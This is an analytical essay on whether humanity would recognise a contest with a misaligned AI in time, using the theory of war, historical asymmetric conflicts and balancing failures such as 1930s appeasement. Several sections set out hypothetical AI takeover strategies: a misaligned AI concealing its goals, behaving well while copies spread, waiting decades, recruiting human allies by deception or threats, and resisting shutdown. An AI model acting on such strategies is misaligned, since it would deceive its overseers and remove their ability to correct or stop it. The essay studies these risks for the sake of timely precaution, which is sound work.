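# Would humanity recognize a contest with misaligned AI as a fight for survival in time?

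## What is the question, and why does it matter?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing in goals line by line, so a system can learn something other than what they intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on what advanced AI can do and how it could go wrong, gives an example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That mistake was harmless, but the worry is that mistaken goals could lead far more capable systems to deceive people or resist shutdown.

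The bad outcome is loss of control, the survey's term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior first. The experimental evidence does not settle the disagreement. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating reflects the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. It covers only systems released up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

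If such a system existed and its goals set it against people, would they realize together, and early enough, that they were in a fight for survival?

### Why a weaker AI might wait

An AI that starts out weaker than humanity has an obvious reason to avoid an open fight, and we can use the theory of war to quantify it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the bargaining model, in which two sides divide a pot of resources. If war destroys a share *d* of the pot and a side wins with probability *p*, that side can expect *p*(1 − *d*) of the original pot from fighting.

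Suppose, using invented figures, that war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and that the AI's chance of winning is 10% today and 70% some years from now. Fighting today is worth 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 of the total to the AI, and fighting later is worth 0.56. For humanity, the value of fighting falls from 0.72 to 0.24 over the same period. So the AI gains by keeping the peace for now, and humanity loses if it goes along.

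Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a shift in that direction. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable in a fairly predictable way, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI increasingly helps to build better AI. States that foresee such a shift sometimes attack before it happens, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. But they have to foresee it. Goldstein suspects that many people will assume AI must always stay docile, and will in effect put their own chance of victory at 1. Enter a 1 for both dates in the example and humanity's prospects come to 0.8 now and 0.8 later, and any reason to hurry has gone. (The model only suits a middle range of power. A system much weaker than people poses little danger, and one vastly stronger would have no more need of strategy than a person stepping on an anthill.)

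Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how misaligned AI might wait before attacking. Karnofsky assumes AI with roughly human abilities and estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Companies would spread the copies through the economy because doing so is profitable. Apart from scattered incidents, the copies would mostly behave while their numbers and influence grew. Open hostility would be a mistake while people could still attack or shut down the few places that house most of the servers. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, describes a much longer wait. An AI that does not age could let decades pass while people came to depend on it for energy, finance and decisions of every kind.

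Both writers reason from what would be advantageous to a misaligned AI, and neither shows that any actual system plans like this. Waiting is also risky for such an AI, because developers might retrain or replace it, or a stronger AI with different goals might arrive first. Either risk could push it to act early and badly. That would be lucky for humanity, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

### Fabius and Hannibal

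A protracted, or Fabian, strategy means avoiding decisive battle and prolonging a contest until the stronger side tires or the balance shifts. The second name comes from Quintus Fabius Maximus. By 217 BC the Carthaginian general Hannibal had invaded Italy and crushed Roman armies in two great battles, and the Romans made Fabius dictator, an office with emergency powers. Plutarch writes in chapter 5 of the *Life of Fabius Maximus* that Fabius avoided battle, camped in the hills out of reach of Hannibal's cavalry, and followed the enemy closely enough to keep them anxious. He had plenty of time, money and men, and meant to wear down a small army that was short of all three. His own soldiers jeered at him. According to Plutarch, only Hannibal understood the strategy, and he tried every trick he knew to force a battle.

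The parallel with AI is loose. Fabius was defending his homeland and had deep reserves, whereas a misaligned AI would be counting on growth. But the story gives two reasons to doubt that determination is a sufficient defense against this kind of strategy. First, Hannibal recognized the strategy at once and never lost the will to fight, staying in Italy for more than a decade, but he had no way to replace what he was losing. Second, the Romans knew they were fighting for survival but could not agree on how to fight. They gave Fabius's impatient deputy, Minucius, equal command, and Fabius had to rescue him from an ambush. The next year they sought the great battle that Fabius had avoided and suffered a catastrophic defeat at Cannae.

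### The argument and its missing premise

A common argument holds that a misaligned AI could not wear humanity down while avoiding a decisive battle, as Fabius tried to do with Hannibal.

1. Protracted strategies beat opponents whose stakes are limited. For a great power in a small distant war, as Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), the fighting takes no automatic priority over its other aims.
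2. In a contest with a misaligned AI, humanity's stakes would be existential: defeat would end its existence, or permanently end its control over its future.
3. Therefore humanity would not tire, and the strategy would fail.

The argument is appealing, and each of its first two steps is reasonable. The conclusion does not follow from them, though. Stakes do no work on their own. What keeps people in a fight is resolve, the willingness to keep bearing costs in order to avoid defeat, and people can only draw resolve from the stakes they are aware of. Somebody whose house is on fire will do almost anything to get out, provided they are awake. To reach the conclusion, the argument needs a further premise between steps 2 and 3:

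*People perceive those stakes, in time, and act on them as one side.*

The question includes the words "in time" because a protracted strategy, by definition, can succeed either by tiring the opponent or by lasting until the balance of power has shifted. The argument covers only the first route. An AI that was growing stronger could take the second if people went about their business for long enough, and any resolve they found afterwards would come too late to help them.

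Whether the missing premise is true affects when precautions are needed. Someone who accepts the argument as it stands has reason to delay expensive precautions, because they expect humanity to respond well once it is fighting for survival. But if people would not recognize that fight in time, the precautions have to be in place before most people see a need for them.

### What recognition requires

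In this report, recognizing a contest as a fight for survival takes three steps. First, people have to believe that the danger is real. Second, they have to put it ahead of other things they want, such as profits or an advantage over a rival. Third, they have to make sacrifices to do something that has some chance of working. A society that believes in the danger but ranks it among its ordinary concerns will behave like a great power in a limited war, even if its survival is at stake.

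People can acknowledge that AI might cause human extinction without treating it as a fight for survival. In 2023 a group of prominent scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The companies went on building more capable AI. In January 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a long memo by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who feared that governments, technology companies and the public were vastly underestimating what could go wrong. The article also reported that Anthropic's latest model and coding tools were attracting wide attention in Silicon Valley, and that AI was doing 90% of the programming for the company's products, including its own AI.

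An executive might sincerely think that a cautious company at the front of the field does more good than one that drops out, so this need not be hypocrisy. Still, people as close to the technology as anyone had said very explicitly that they believed in the danger, and up to that point their belief had not stopped them from trying to build the next system.

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer regain control, whatever they believe or want. This is stricter than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition of loss of control, which also includes cases where people could recover at enormous cost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, severe enough disruption could take people past the point of no return even if no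 AI gained control. There might be no clear event, such as a surrender or the capture of a capital, to mark when it happened.

Recognition comes in time if action can still take effect before the point of no return. This means that *R* + *L* must be earlier than *N*, where *R* is the date by which people believe in the danger and give it priority, *L* is the time their response then needs to work, and *N* is the point of no return.

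The lag *L* is easy to forget, and it can be long. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. If the point of no return were five years away and an effective international agreement took three, people would have two years to become convinced of a danger that might look remote the whole time. Shutting down a data center is much quicker if somebody already has the authority to order it and knows which one to shut down.

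Because nobody knows *N* in advance, governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act on thin evidence, they may choose measures that are useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society exposed. Governments that wait are betting that the evidence will become clear before *N* − *L*.

### How the premise could fail, and what each side expects

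The missing premise could fail in three ways. First, people who earn money from AI, or simply find it useful, may accept that it is dangerous but still care more about the gains. Second, the signs may stay ambiguous until it is too late for any response to work. Third, people may see that something is wrong but disagree about how serious it is or what to do, as the Romans did when they faced Hannibal, and some may side with the AIs. Karnofsky imagines AIs recruiting human allies through deception, threats and sincere promises of good treatment later. These failures can also reinforce one another, since a company whose income depends on a system has a motive to explain away the early signs of trouble.

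People who trust the premise expect humanity to start fighting once it sees the signs. A takeover by AI would be bad for almost everyone, so people should have fewer competing interests than in a civil war and a strong incentive to cooperate. Humanity would also begin with enormous material advantages. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how far such advantages can make up for a gap in skill by playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, with some of its pieces removed. titotal, a casual player with an estimated rating of about 1100 to Stockfish's 3549, won nine games out of ten when Stockfish had no queen. With two bishops removed, the games split about evenly, and with one rook removed, titotal needed some 50 games to win once. titotal draws only a modest lesson from this, because the real world offers secrets, new technology and betrayal,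 all of which favor the cleverer side. But cleverness cannot overcome every material advantage, and humanity might have a large enough one if it discovered a rogue AI early.

Skeptics dispute that "if". One reader replied to titotal that no superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, would let humans discover there was a fight until it was sure of winning. On this view, people would never see a contest. Every suspicious act would have an innocent explanation, the system would remain useful to somebody, and anyone calling for drastic measures would sound hysterical. Karnofsky, by contrast, guesses that there will be some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, and the people in them can still go from not fighting to fighting very quickly.

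## Do people fight according to what is at stake, or what they believe is at stake?

The expectation that humanity would not tire of fighting a misaligned AI draws on a theory about why powerful states tire of fighting weaker ones. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Andrew Mack set out to explain why industrial powers were sending far larger forces than in the age of conquest, often against the same countries, and getting worse results. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000, but by 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and still lost. The United States later sent some 500,000 to Vietnam and also lost.

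### Why the stronger side gives up

Mack's explanation starts with the fact that the weaker side cannot invade the stronger side's country. Algeria's rebels could not invade France, and the Vietnamese communists could not invade the United States, but both faced foreign troops in their own country. The war was total for them but limited for the stronger side, whose country would survive a humiliating and expensive defeat. This difference in how much each side stands to lose is an interest asymmetry.

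A limited war has to compete with everything else a country wants. Governments can raise taxes, conscript the young and postpone other plans when survival is at stake, because most people accept these sacrifices as necessary. In a limited war, people can reasonably ask why they should make them, so governments commit only a fraction of what they have. By Mack's figures, American troops in Vietnam at the 1968 peak were less than a quarter of one percent of the US population.

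If the war ends quickly, none of this matters much. If it drags on, opposition grows as the toll rises. Casualties hurt the stronger side mainly by causing disputes at home, since it can reinforce its army. Soldiers lose patience as well, and Mack points to the mutinies, desertions and murders of officers in the last American years in Vietnam. People also start to object to the methods. Mack contrasts the protests over napalm and defoliants in Vietnam with the lack of outrage in Britain over the bombing of Dresden, and attributes the difference largely to what each public thought it was fighting for. Eventually the war's opponents prevail, and the stronger power withdraws without having been defeated militarily.

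France went through this whole sequence in Algeria. A few days after the fighting began in 1954, the French interior minister, François Mitterrand, said "the only negotiation is war". France eventually sent 400,000 men. In the Battle of Algiers, General Massu's troops destroyed the rebels' organization in the city, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. Yet within four years Charles de Gaulle granted everything the rebels had first demanded, and more, with the support of most of the French population. Massu's use of torture had helped to turn opinion, but Mack thinks the war's burden on the French themselves did more.

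The turning point in Vietnam was the Tet offensive of 1968. It was a heavy defeat for the communists, measured by deaths. But President Johnson decided not to run again, and for the first time Washington refused its commanders' request for more troops (another 200,000), even though the military situation had worsened.

Mack called this a framework, not a tested model, and most of his cases are wars that the weaker side won, so they cannot show how often the process fails. One of his observations is closer to a real test. The French settlers in Algeria were on the same side of the same war as the rest of France, but France could leave, while the settlers lived there and stood to lose their whole position in the country. The settlers resisted independence bitterly, and some turned to terrorism and the French army had to hunt them down.

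### A rival explanation

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft put more weight on strategy. From a standard data set of wars since 1800, he selected those in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's result because great powers have commitments elsewhere. By that measure, the United States was about 50 times as powerful as North Vietnam.

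He then classified each side's strategy as direct, meaning it targets the enemy's forces, or indirect, meaning it targets the enemy's will to fight. For a weak side, an indirect strategy usually means guerrilla warfare. For a strong side, it means what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, such as the systematic killing of civilians. If both sides choose the same kind of strategy, the weaker side has no protection from the stronger side's power. If they choose different kinds, the weaker side can avoid the stronger side's attacks and prolong the war.

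The results fit the theory. The stronger side won 76% of the wars with matching strategies, and the weaker side won 63% of those with mismatched ones. Mismatched wars also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years against 2.7. Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars*, the 2005 book that followed the article, extends the count to 2003 and reports that the weaker side won 28.5% of 200 wars. The weaker side's share of wins rose with each half-century. The first column of figures below comes from the book and the second from the article, whose last period ends in 1998.

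| Period | Wars the weaker side won | Wars with mismatched strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 20.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 34.9% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 51.2% | 22.2% |

The two columns rise together, but strategy explains less of the trend than this suggests. If the weaker side had always won 24% of matched wars and 63% of mismatched ones, the change in strategies would have raised its share of victories from about 26% in the first period to 33% in the last. Its share actually rose from 12% to 51%, so other things must have changed too. The coding also involved some rough choices. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, and he had to reduce Vietnam, where he found four combinations of strategies, to a single entry.

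The same trend appears in a separate count by the historian Max Boot, which Ballow (2016) cites in *Why Irregulars Win*. Boot counted 443 irregular conflicts since 1775. Guerrillas and other irregular fighters won about a quarter of them, but 40% of those since 1945. Ballow also examined 17 such conflicts since the Second World War and concluded that unequal motivation only partly explains the results.

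So strong powers can lose because they care less, but a weaker opponent can also beat them by avoiding the kind of fight they are good at, for example by prolonging the war.

### Distant wars that leaders thought were vital

Arreguín-Toft makes three objections to Mack. First, if the structure of a conflict decides its outcome, it is hard to see why some wars between strong and weak sides end quickly and others last for years. Second, a fixed gap in power cannot explain why weak sides win more often than they used to. Third, and this is the objection that bears on AI, Mack infers how much a strong state cares about winning from how strong it is. He reasons that a weak country cannot threaten a powerful one's survival, so the powerful one must have little interest in winning, but leaders do not always see it that way.

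Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders reasoned that the empire depended on India, India on the sea route around the Cape of Good Hope, and the route on holding the Cape Colony. This reasoning led them to see two small republics in the interior of southern Africa as a matter of imperial survival.

American leaders reasoned similarly about Vietnam. *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, a policy paper from 1964, predicted that losing the country would leave even the Philippines shaky and greatly increase the threat to India, Australia, New Zealand, Taiwan, Korea and Japan. The next year, an official draft, *Annex-Plan of Action for South Vietnam* (1965), assigned 70% of the American aim to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a guarantor, 20% to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10% to helping the people of South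 Vietnam. These percentages are one official's shorthand, not a measurement, but they are consistent with the Pentagon Papers, the secret official history of the war. As The New York Times summarized that history, the main American interest was at first to contain communism and later to protect US power, influence and prestige, whatever the conditions in Vietnam.

According to Arreguín-Toft, American leaders limited the war because they feared that using more force would bring in China and start a third world war, not because they thought little was at stake. If he is right, we cannot judge how much a government believes is at stake just from how hard it fights.

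The objection weakens Mack's inference from power to interest, but not the rest of his theory. Mack thought the outcome ultimately depends on what the war's critics think their country could lose and how much political influence they have, regardless of whether the government's claims about vital interests are true. Both his theory and the objection tie resolve to the stakes people perceive.

Perceived stakes do not fully determine how hard people fight. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer argued, in the summary of a talk at UC Santa Barbara, that resolve comes from both the situation and character. People differ in patience, self-control, attitudes to risk and concern for honor, so two leaders who agree about the danger may still differ in what they will bear to avoid it.

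### Two kinds of mistake

If how hard a power fights depends on what it believes is at stake, it will probably fight harder than it needs to when it overestimates the stakes and not hard enough when it underestimates them.

It is hard to explain how much effort the United States put into the Vietnam War by what was actually at stake. It kept combat troops there for eight years, and spent enormous numbers of lives and amounts of money, because the loss of South Vietnam was supposed to endanger half of Asia. South Vietnam fell in 1975. Laos and Cambodia also came under communist rule, but India, Japan and Australia did not, and the survival of the United States was not in danger.

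The beliefs of American voters, as well as those of officials, affected how the war ended. Arreguín-Toft notes that by 1969 American forces had defeated the North militarily, and that the North Vietnamese waited, sure that American opinion would force a withdrawal. Officials had led the public to expect a quick victory, and when it did not come, voters decided that the war was not worth continuing. This suggests that people do eventually correct mistaken beliefs about their stakes, but the correction took years, and the delay did not threaten the survival of the United States. A country that underestimated its stakes might not have years to correct the mistake.

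Examples of that opposite mistake are harder to find in this literature because researchers who study wars are mostly studying people who realized they ought to fight. Arreguín-Toft's data, for example, include only wars that killed at least a thousand people a year in battle. If a side never realized it ought to fight, there would be no war to include in the data.

The nearest case in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* is occupied Europe in the Second World War. Mack writes that most people in the occupied countries saw surrender as a more workable choice than resistance, at least until the war turned against Germany. Communists often led the resistance after Hitler attacked the Soviet Union, because for them surrender meant extermination. The groups who saw their own survival at stake fought, and many of their neighbors did not. The case is not a clean one, however. Many of the people who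 kept their heads down may have understood the danger perfectly well and simply doubted that resistance could succeed. Others were right that they personally could live through an occupation. (States that misjudged a mortal threat make a better test, and the next section turns to them.)

People can also keep fighting because they underestimate how much they will suffer for it. After the British captured the first Boer capital in March 1900, the Boer commanders were closely split over whether to surrender. According to Arreguín-Toft, their trust in British restraint was the deciding factor in favor of a guerrilla war. The British later held Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. If the commanders had foreseen this, they might well have surrendered.

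### How humanity could act like a distant power

Humanity could have everything to lose and still behave like France in Algeria.

In Mack's account, people treat a war as limited when the opponent seems weak and unable to threaten them directly. An AI that ran on their electricity, answered their questions and appeared to have an off switch would give that impression, so restraining it would look like one expense among many. Suppose a government ordered companies to leave expensive chips idle, or to withdraw a system that hospitals and banks had come to rely on. The people who lost out would ask what they were getting in return, and the government could only point to another year without a disaster. They would see the same thing whether the precautions were working, there had never been any danger, or the AI was waiting to act.

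French voters who wanted to leave Algeria judged sensibly, because the war did not threaten France. People could want to drop the restrictions on AI without being stupid or corrupt either. They would be reasoning in the same way, but from a false belief about what they could lose.

Overconfidence would make this worse. Mack observed that strong powers typically enter wars against weaker opponents expecting to win, and Arreguín-Toft adds that this expectation makes them impatient when victory is delayed. Goldstein suspects that people will be similarly overconfident about AI and assume it must stay docile. A public that has heard for years that someone can always shut AI off is not ready for a long and difficult effort, even if it accepts that there is a problem.

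Fatalism could also keep people from fighting. If people resist only when resistance looks workable, as Mack thought, then someone who believes that nothing can stop AI has as little reason to make sacrifices as someone who sees no danger.

### Nowhere to withdraw to

Unlike a distant power, humanity could not withdraw from a losing contest with a misaligned AI. *Are We at War?* opens with the last American soldier in Afghanistan walking to the last transport plane out of Kabul, late one night at the end of August 2021. The United States had lost a twenty-year war, but the country survived. If a misaligned AI won, people would have to live with the result, and they might not survive at all.

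We should therefore expect people's resolve to rise as the danger comes closer, whereas a distant power's resolve tends to fall as its losses mount. There is decent historical support for this. *How Do Wars End* recounts that European rulers were willing to come to terms with Napoleon after losing major battles, but from 1807 onward their peoples, who were suffering under French occupation, chose to fight on. German bombing stiffened British resolve in the Second World War, and American bombing did the same in North Vietnam. In Algeria, the first wave of French repression turned most of the population against France, which the rebels had not managed to do on their own. This pattern is probably the best reason to think that humanity would fight back.

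In each of these cases, though, the enemy's own actions persuaded people of the stakes. People felt the occupation or the bombs, and they knew who was responsible. An AI following a protracted strategy would try to avoid giving them that kind of evidence. Meanwhile, people could drop the expensive precautions and get on with their lives, which would feel very much like going home, and for a while nothing bad would happen.

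Late resolve helps only people who still have the means to resist. The Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus, held out against the Russian empire from 1830 to 1859. They raided Russian forts, then disappeared into the beech forests of Chechnya or retreated to mountain strongholds that only heavy artillery could break. Arreguín-Toft describes how the Russians eventually cut down the forests and destroyed the strongholds with artillery. The Murids still had as much at stake, but their resistance soon collapsed because they had lost the terrain they depended on to fight.

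Even with somewhere to hide, determined insurgents usually need an opponent that can accept losing. Algeria's rebels held out until voters in France had had enough, without defeating the French army. A misaligned AI would have no voters, and if people meant to shut it down, it would have no safe place to withdraw to, so its position would be more like that of the settlers in Algeria than that of France. Ballow found that internal conflicts in which both sides were equally motivated tended to be long and bloody, and most ended in negotiation. People could not count on determination alone to win such a war.

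How much stubbornness helps also depends on what the other side needs. Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a profile of a researcher who studies military interventions, gives figures from her 2008 paper. When major powers wanted something they could take by brute force, they succeeded 75% of the time, in 15 months on average. When they needed the target to comply, they succeeded less than half the time, and the average intervention lasted 36 months. An AI that still relied on people to run power stations and repair its servers would need their compliance, so a general refusal to work could do it serious harm. Once machines could do those jobs, even a firm refusal would do the AI very little harm.

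## How often have threatened states seen the danger in time?

Lists of wars leave out the threats that nobody fought. Scholars of international relations therefore also study periods when one state was becoming strong enough to dominate its neighbors, and ask what the neighbors did about it.

According to balance-of-power theory, threatened states should often have seen the danger in time. The theory assumes that states want to survive as independent powers, so when one threatens to dominate the rest, the others will build up their strength or ally against it, which scholars call balancing. If enough states do this, domination should be rare. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) calls such domination hegemony and defines it as one state's effective control over the foreign policy of others.

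States can balance externally, by putting aside their smaller quarrels and forming an alliance, or internally, by arming and by copying whatever made the rising state strong. The theory does not expect every state to join in. A distant state may leave the work to the rising power's neighbors, who have more to fear and can fight on home ground, which scholars call buck-passing. A very weak state may side with the rising power in the hope of better treatment, because its resistance would make no difference, which they call bandwagoning. But the theory expects strong states close to the danger to act, and expects their efforts to be enough.

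If threatened states reliably responded in time, that would be good evidence that people would also respond to a misaligned AI in time. Governments have watched one another for threats to their survival for thousands of years, and they probably have more practice with this danger than with any other.

### Eight cases from outside modern Europe

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory to explain modern Europe and tested it mostly there. One group tried it on other times and places, and published the results in an article, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues' *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), and in a book edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth. The book's eight case studies include the Assyrian empire between 900 and 600 BC, the Greek cities that faced Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

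The theory fit these cases poorly. Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome "over and over again" was hegemony. Threatened states might have tried to balance and failed, so they looked separately at what those states had done.

Some threatened states saw the danger. In the Third Samnite War (298–290 BC), the Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls formed a coalition against Rome. According to ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a series on a military history blog, the coalition included nearly every non-Greek power that Rome had not already absorbed. Rome won, and beat at least one more such coalition on its way to dominating the Mediterranean. Its enemies had recognized the danger, put aside their differences and fought, but they lost because Rome was already too strong or because it was lucky.

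Kaufman and colleagues list several other things that could stop threatened states from balancing, and treat them as hypotheses to test against the cases. One is uncertainty about where the danger lies. If several states are trying to expand, a coalition against one of them may clear the way for another. A state may also reasonably side with a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbor, and later discover that it has helped the stronger power defeat its main rival.

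Another obstacle is that each state would rather let the others do the fighting. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rising power has four neighbors. Each will lose 30 if the rising power wins, and each loses 10 if it joins a coalition. Each neighbor that joins raises the chance of stopping the rising power by 25 percentage points. A neighbor that joins therefore gives up 10 to save itself an expected 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, so it does better by staying out, whatever the others do. If all four reason this way, each loses 30, when each would have lost only 10 if all had joined. The coalition fails to form even though all four judge the danger correctly.

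A rising power can make this worse by giving some of its neighbors a reason to stay out. In ancient China, Qi stayed out of the fighting while Qin conquered its five other rivals one at a time. Qi then surrendered in 221 BC almost without resistance.

Domestic opposition can also keep a state from responding to a threat. Copying a successful rival may mean reforming taxes, the army or the civil service, and powerful people resist such reforms because they lose by them. If the rival is good at governing what it conquers, each conquest makes it stronger, so responding gets harder the longer its neighbors wait.

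These cases show that states often fail to stop a rising power, but not how often they fail because they didn't see it coming. A single hegemony can result from dozens of decisions by different governments, some of which understood the danger but were too weak to do anything about it.

### Europe did better, on land

Modern Europe is the main evidence on the other side. Jack Levy and William Thompson found that over the last five centuries, the great powers there generally balanced against states that threatened to dominate the continent. Levy (2022), summarizing this research, adds that balancing has blocked hegemony in Europe for about a thousand years, and says he and Thompson are still trying to explain why places such as ancient China were different.

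Part of the answer may be that Europe kept receiving help from outside. Kaufman and colleagues cite an older argument that new powers at the edges of the European system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly opposed whichever state was rising at its center.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the same five centuries, coalitions against the leading sea power were much less common than coalitions against a dominant land power. As the sea power grew stronger, the coalitions against it became fewer and smaller, and states more often allied with it than against it. Their explanation is that sea powers mostly want access to markets, whereas a dominant land power may want its neighbors' territory. States apparently respond to what they think a rival wants, as well as to how strong it is.

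Even in recent European history, alliances are not the usual response to a threat. In *Balancing in Neorealism*, Parent and Rosato (2015) report that great powers over the past two centuries have typically avoided alliances but have consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. The two pairs of scholars cover different periods and ask different questions, so their findings can both be right. Still, a government can arm on its own much more easily than it can join a common effort.

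### Why governments respond too weakly

In *Unanswered Threats*, the political scientist Randall Schweller (2004) looks for the explanation inside the threatened state. He calls the problem underbalancing, which occurs when states fail to recognize a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or react in "paltry and imprudent ways". These failures roughly match the three steps of recognition: belief, priority and action.

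Balance-of-power theory treats a state as if it were one person. Schweller objects that the decision to spend money on arms or make an alliance is made by politicians with careers and rivals. He explains their decisions with four variables, which E-International Relations' *Review* of his book sets out.

Elite consensus is how much leaders agree that there is a threat, and agree on what kind it is and what to do about it. Elite cohesion is how well the leadership can work together. Leaders split by long-running feuds may rank foreign dangers differently, prefer different allies, or use the issue to take office from one another. These two variables mainly affect whether a state is *willing* to balance.

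The other two affect whether it *can* balance, because balancing takes money and soldiers that a government has to get from its people. Social cohesion is how far people feel they belong to the same society and owe it something. Government vulnerability is how easily the government could fall. A vulnerable government may not dare to raise taxes, and may even fear the army it would have to mobilize.

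So a government's leaders might all agree about the danger and still be unable to raise the money to respond. Schweller concludes that fragmented states, whose leaders are constrained by domestic politics, are the most likely to underbalance.

Unity does not guarantee good judgment, however. Schweller counts Stalin among the leaders who want so badly to avoid war that they interpret the evidence to make it look unlikely. Stalin didn't need the approval of a parliament or voters, yet Germany still surprised him in June 1941. In the 1860s, Paraguay was extraordinarily cohesive, while Argentina and Brazil were divided and slow to respond to it. But Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López, wrongly assumed that Argentina was as divided as it had been a decade earlier. Argentina and Brazil suffered for their slow response, but they were strong enough to win the war anyway.

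The obvious objection to the theory is that it benefits from hindsight. For Schweller, a state underbalances only if the aggressor was dangerous and unappeasable and the state's own efforts were essential to stop it. We now know that Hitler was dangerous and unappeasable, but a government at the time has to guess an opponent's intentions from its behavior. According to E-International Relations, Schweller never fully answers this objection, although he admits the difficulty and hopes his framework will help people judge threats as they develop.

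A rising power is not always a mortal threat. From 1895 Britain made a series of significant concessions to the United States, beginning with a dispute over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. Paul Kennedy's *A Time to Appease* calls this one of the most exceptional acts of appeasement in the period. The United States later overtook Britain and then fought on its side in two world wars. If Britain had treated American growth as a threat to its survival, it might have made an enemy of a country it later needed.

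### Britain and France before the Second World War

Hitler took power in Germany in January 1933. Britain and France, which had beaten Germany in 1918, had more than six years before they went to war with it again.

| Date | What Germany did | How Britain and France responded |
|---|---|---|
| March 1935 | Announced conscription and an air force, both in breach of the peace treaty | Protested; in June, Britain agreed to a German fleet 35% the size of its own |
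| March 1936 | Sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarized | Protested but took no military action |
| March 1938 | Annexed Austria | Protested; France was between governments |
| September 1938 | Demanded the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia | Agreed to the transfer at Munich |
| March 1939 | Occupied Prague | Promised to defend Poland; Britain introduced conscription soon after |
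| September 1939 | Invaded Poland | Declared war |

Schweller explains British behavior mostly by the country's priorities. The First World War had exhausted Britain, and recovery at home came before spending on defense against Germany. Britain's leaders also thought that an old-fashioned alliance policy would put domestic policy at the mercy of their allies. They "refused to put at risk their ability to stabilize the domestic political system" for the sake of more security abroad, in words quoted by E-International Relations.

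Personal ambition played a part too. Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, had staked his political success on a peaceful settlement. The people calling for a harder line, such as Winston Churchill, were his rivals, and he opposed them partly for electoral reasons.

Schweller is less clear about whether Chamberlain misread Hitler. He writes that Churchill's assessment proved more accurate, but denies that Chamberlain's came from misperception or naivety. Soon afterwards he accuses Chamberlain of hubris for believing he knew what Hitler intended. E-International Relations reasonably objects that someone who wrongly thinks he knows another person's intentions has misperceived them.

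France had even more reason to be afraid, because it shared a border with Germany and had fought much of the last war on its own soil. But French society was deeply divided by ideology and class, and in Schweller's account a weak political system encouraged muddled, indecisive leadership. As a result, France did not seriously address the growing threat.

French policy toward the Soviet Union shows how such divisions could hinder a response to a threat. France signed a pact with Moscow in 1935, which might have given Hitler a strong enemy on each side. But French leaders never turned it into a working military alliance, partly because many conservatives and generals distrusted the communists too much. Leaders could agree that Germany was dangerous and still disagree about whether it was the greatest threat.

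### Blindness or buying time?

Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue that British leaders knew what they were doing, which would change much of this account. Their paper, *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, defines appeasement as a strategy of sustained, one-sided concessions meant to avoid war, at least for a while, and distinguishes three reasons for it. A state may hope to remove the other side's grievances for good, to settle a lesser quarrel so that it can concentrate on a greater threat, or to gain time to arm and find allies for a war it expects.

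Ripsman and Levy think that Britain appeased Hitler mainly to buy time, whereas the usual story assumes that Chamberlain hoped to satisfy him for good. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. By the Rhineland crisis of 1936, these leaders believed that the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favor and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade.

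This argument has some merit. A committee of senior officials warned the cabinet as early as 1934 that Germany was the long-term enemy to plan for. In the summer of 1940, Britain held off the German air force with modern fighters and radar stations, most of which it lacked at the time of Munich. But Germany was arming over the same period, and it took over the Czech army's tanks and some excellent arms factories without a fight. The argument is not settled, and three other scholars replied to the article in Barros, Imlay and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2009).

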